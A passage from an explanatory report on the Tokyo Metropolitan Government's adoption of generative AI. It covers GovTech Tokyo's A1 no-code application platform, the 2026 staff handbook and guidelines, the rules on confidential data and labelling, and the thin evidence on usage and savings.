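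The platform opened to the Bureau in July 2025 and to staff of all bureaus in September, according to GovTech Tokyo's *2025年度(令和7年度)事業報告書* (2026). It went into full operation for about 60,000 metropolitan employees in April 2026 under the name A1, pronounced "Eiichi", after Eiichi Shibusawa, a founder of modern Japanese industry.

In its annual report, GovTech Tokyo confirms the April launch but also says the rollout to 60,000 staff began in September 2025. September was probably the start of a trial and April the formal launch. In its launch announcement, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government (2026) describes the months from September as trial operation and says it had since settled the rules of use and other arrangements. Many staff could therefore have been using the platform for half a year before its official launch.

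A1 lets an official make a small application for a particular job without writing code. Suppose an office keeps answering the same questions about travel expenses. An official could build an application for this in four steps:

1. Register the office's manual and the relevant regulations on the platform as text.
2. Choose a language model that suits the task.
3. Set out what the application should do with a question, including what it should leave out of its answers.
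4. Share the finished application with colleagues, who can then ask it questions in ordinary language.

The model can draw on a manual that the official has registered, so it can answer questions about one office's procedures that a general chatbot would be unlikely to cover. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's Tokyo AI Strategy of July 2025 gives almost the same example, in which AI answers specialist questions using manuals and regulations. Applications can also exchange data with existing software through an API.

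An application can still invent an answer that is not in its source material. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's handbook for staff, *東京都AI導入・活用ガイドラインに基づく生成AI利用の手引き* (2026), includes a technique for reducing that risk. In its example, a user gives Microsoft 365 Copilot the handbook itself, asks how to renew a driving licence, and tells the tool to report if the document does not cover this. Copilot correctly replies that it does not. This was an easy test because the handbook contains nothing about driving licences. A manual that covers a similar case but not the one in question would be a harder test.

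Sharing could help staff who do not know what to use AI for. Each of them had to adapt the casebook's prompts, but with A1, one person who understands both the job and the tool can do this once for a whole office. But sharing also spreads mistakes. If the regulations change and nobody replaces the registered copy, every user gets the old rule.

GovTech Tokyo also intends municipalities to reuse the applications, which it calls "digital public goods". A city would usually have to replace the Tokyo regulations in an application with its own before relying on it. Municipalities may also have to pay, since GovTech Tokyo has worked out price plans for supplying them with the software it develops.

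The foundation has built some applications itself for use across the government. One helps officials draft contract specifications, and another uses the metropolitan assembly's minutes to help them prepare answers for the assembly. Taku Yamaguchi had asked Governor Koike about preparing assembly answers with AI, among other uses, in June 2023, and less than three years later Tokyo was promoting an application for it.

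### Four documents and what each one governs

Version 2.0 was written for staff using a text chatbot. By 2026 Tokyo had separated its general policy, its instructions for people running AI projects and its advice for everyone else.

| Document | Date | Main readers | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0 | April 2024 | All staff | Use of text-generating AI in the shared tools |
| Tokyo AI Strategy | July 2025 | The whole government | Aims, principles and levels of caution for AI of every kind |
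| AI Adoption and Use Guidelines | March 2026 | Staff in charge of AI projects | How to plan, buy, test, run and retire an AI system |
| 2026 handbook | 30 March 2026 | Individual employees | Everyday use of generative AI |

The strategy commits Tokyo to using AI throughout its administration, partly because the working population is expected to shrink. It sets five principles, one of which leaves final decisions and responsibility with people. It also sorts uses into blue, yellow and red. Staff should actively pursue blue uses, such as a chatbot that gives residents scripted information. Yellow uses, such as notices tailored to a resident's circumstances, need more care. For red uses, Tokyo will watch how the technology and the law develop. The strategy includes no example of AI deciding and acting without a person.

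The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Tokyo AI Adoption and Use Guidelines* (2026) give instructions for each stage of a project. Their English summary separates actions that staff must always take from those that are recommended. For the tailored notices, staff must test the AI for bias and security problems, but reviewing the existing workflow is only recommended. The government also tells project staff to use the shared tools, including A1, unless they expect clearly better results from another product.

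### From four rules to four checkpoints

The handbook keeps the four subjects of the 2023 rules but calls them "checkpoints". It also keeps the ban on unapproved AI and private devices, with the same warning about disciplinary action. Bureaus can now get permission to use outside AI services as well as the shared tools.

| Subject | Version 2.0 (2024) | Handbook (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | Never enter class A; classes B and C allowed in approved tools | Class A also allowed in the three shared tools, with great care |
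| Copyright | Avoid prompts likely to imitate a work; check output before publishing | Check prompts and output; AI output may itself lack copyright protection |
| Accuracy | Users must check the basis of an answer themselves | Users must check the basis, with several employees checking where necessary |
| Labelling | Label output used externally without changes | Label output used externally |

The handbook drops the word "unchanged" from the labelling rule, so a small edit no longer removes the need for a label. This brings Tokyo's rule close to Chiba City's. It is still unclear how much an official must rewrite an AI's answer before it counts as the official's own text. It is also unclear whether an official who reads an AI-drafted answer aloud in the assembly has to mention the AI, because the handbook's sample label is a written one.

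The guidelines for project staff, issued in the same month, still call for a label on output used "as is". They refer staff to the handbook for their own use of generative AI, so an employee writing a notice should follow the handbook's broader rule. Someone who reads only the guidelines could easily miss that rule.

Version 2.0 had added copyright advice on pictures because Copilot could generate them. Before publishing a generated picture, staff were to ask a patent attorney or another specialist, or run an image search for similar works. The label also applied to pictures.

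The handbook also warns of the opposite risk, that nobody may own the AI's output. Copyright protects human creative expression, so an unedited AI slogan or drawing may have no protection, and Tokyo might be unable to stop a company from copying it. It therefore recommends treating AI output as a draft and adding creative changes, which improve the chance of protection but do not guarantee it.

The Tokyo Metropolitan Government says its internal AI advice desk received many enquiries from staff about publishing AI output. The guidelines recommend keeping the prompts so that the government can show that a work did not derive from an existing one. A saved prompt would show that the official had not asked for an imitation, but not which works the model was trained on.

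### Why staff may now enter confidential data

The largest change concerns Confidentiality A, the class of information that includes personal data. Under the handbook, an official who wants help with a resident's complaint can enter the whole text, including the sender's name, into any of the three shared tools. Staff can also use the AI to summarise emails and online meetings that contain personal information.

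The handbook states only that the Bureau allowed class A information after verifying security. It does not describe the tests or state who ran them or when. The permission may be older than the handbook, since staff had been using Microsoft 365 Copilot for a year by then.

The Bureau had justified the ban on the grounds that Tokyo had to rely on an outside provider's security. That reason still applies to the two Microsoft products. It may partly apply to A1 too, because Tokyo may not run the language models behind the platform, even though it was built in-house. The Bureau must have concluded that the remaining risk was small enough to accept, or that the benefit had grown.

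The benefit of allowing personal data had certainly grown. Staff can follow a ban on personal data when they paste selected text into a separate chatbot, but this is much harder with an assistant inside Outlook, where almost every message contains a name. The handbook's examples of emails and meetings suggest that this mattered, although the Bureau does not give it as a reason. The added exposure may also be smaller than it appears, because if an email is already in Microsoft's cloud, summarising it there does not give it to a new company.

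The handbook's assurances about storage are narrower than the earlier ones. The Bureau says it has confirmed that none of the three tools stores input for training, but it does not repeat the earlier statement that nothing stays on the server. A tool could meet the new assurance and still keep input for another purpose, such as a log.

The new wording may simply be more accurate. A1 has to keep the manuals and other files that staff register, because its applications draw on them. The 2026 guidelines also recommend keeping logs so that staff can later examine how an AI system reached a result. But an intruder would want those logs and files, and a leak would do more harm with class A information in them.

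Tokyo also strengthened its security in other ways. In December 2025 it opened a cybersecurity centre, which began monitoring Microsoft 365 and other important systems. On 26 March 2026, four days before the handbook came out, GovTech Tokyo announced that it had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Neither the monitoring nor the certification is an assessment of whether a particular AI tool is safe for residents' records. The certificate concerns how GovTech Tokyo manages information, and the list of monitored systems does not name A1.

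Some risks arise within the government. An application built on a set of case files could show one resident's details to an official who needed only the general procedure. The handbook therefore requires builders to make their applications delete or mask confidential details that the answer does not need. This relies heavily on builders who, by design, need no technical training. A builder's mistake would also affect everyone who uses the shared application, whereas a careless prompt usually affects one conversation.

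Tokyo has been more cautious elsewhere. It bans highly private information from the generative AI that about 160,000 teachers and pupils can use in its 256 metropolitan schools. It also removed names and other personal information from data on about 220,000 households for a system that predicts which public housing units will fall vacant. Many of the school users are children, and a vacancy forecast doesn't need names, while a reply to a complaint often does, so neither case shows that the office rule is wrong. The housing project does suggest that a sensible test for A1 applications is whether the job needs the personal details.

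Staff still need to know the three classes of information, because an AI service that another bureau has bought may not accept class A information. Confidential details also remain confidential when they reappear in a summary, so an official who safely enters a complaint in Copilot could still cause a leak by forwarding the result.

### Applications, users and savings

By March 2026 the organisations using A1 had created more than 4,800 applications, according to GovTech Tokyo. That is equivalent to about one for every 12 or 13 metropolitan employees, though the total covers every organisation on the platform. It also includes applications no longer in use, some of which were probably abandoned experiments. A few officials could have produced a large share of the total. The figure is good evidence that people could build applications without programming, but it gives little indication of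 how many staff did so.

The 60,000, like the 50,000 in 2023, is the number of staff allowed to use the tool, not the number who use it. Neither GovTech Tokyo's annual report nor its business report gives the number of active A1 users or the working time saved. For other work, the foundation calculates that buying software and equipment jointly with municipalities saved about 1.07 billion yen in fiscal 2025. It also reports that a payment to residents that once took about 20 days can now arrive the same day through its app.

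*AI platform boosts efficiency in Tokyo administration*, a Digital Watch news summary, makes a stronger claim, reporting early results of faster work and lower costs. It refers to municipal operations, so it is weak evidence about the metropolitan government's own staff. Savings in a municipality that built one useful application would not necessarily extend to 60,000 people in very different jobs.

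Tokyo's own guidelines call for better evidence. Staff must review the results of each running digital service every year alongside the budget request, and are instructed to keep checking how many people use an AI system and what it achieves. If nobody needs the AI any more, they should consider closing it. For A1, such a review could start by separating applications that people open every week from those only their creators have tried.

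The next tool is for a much smaller group. In May 2026 Tokyo and GovTech Tokyo invited universities and research institutions to help develop a Japanese AI model specialised in administrative work, with a budget of up to 110 million yen for fiscal 2026, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Recruitment of Research Institutions for Joint Research on Administration-Specific Domestic AI Model* (2026). That budget does not cover A1. The project's specification limits the new model to officials in charge of particular tasks, with about two more tasks to follow in fiscal 2027.
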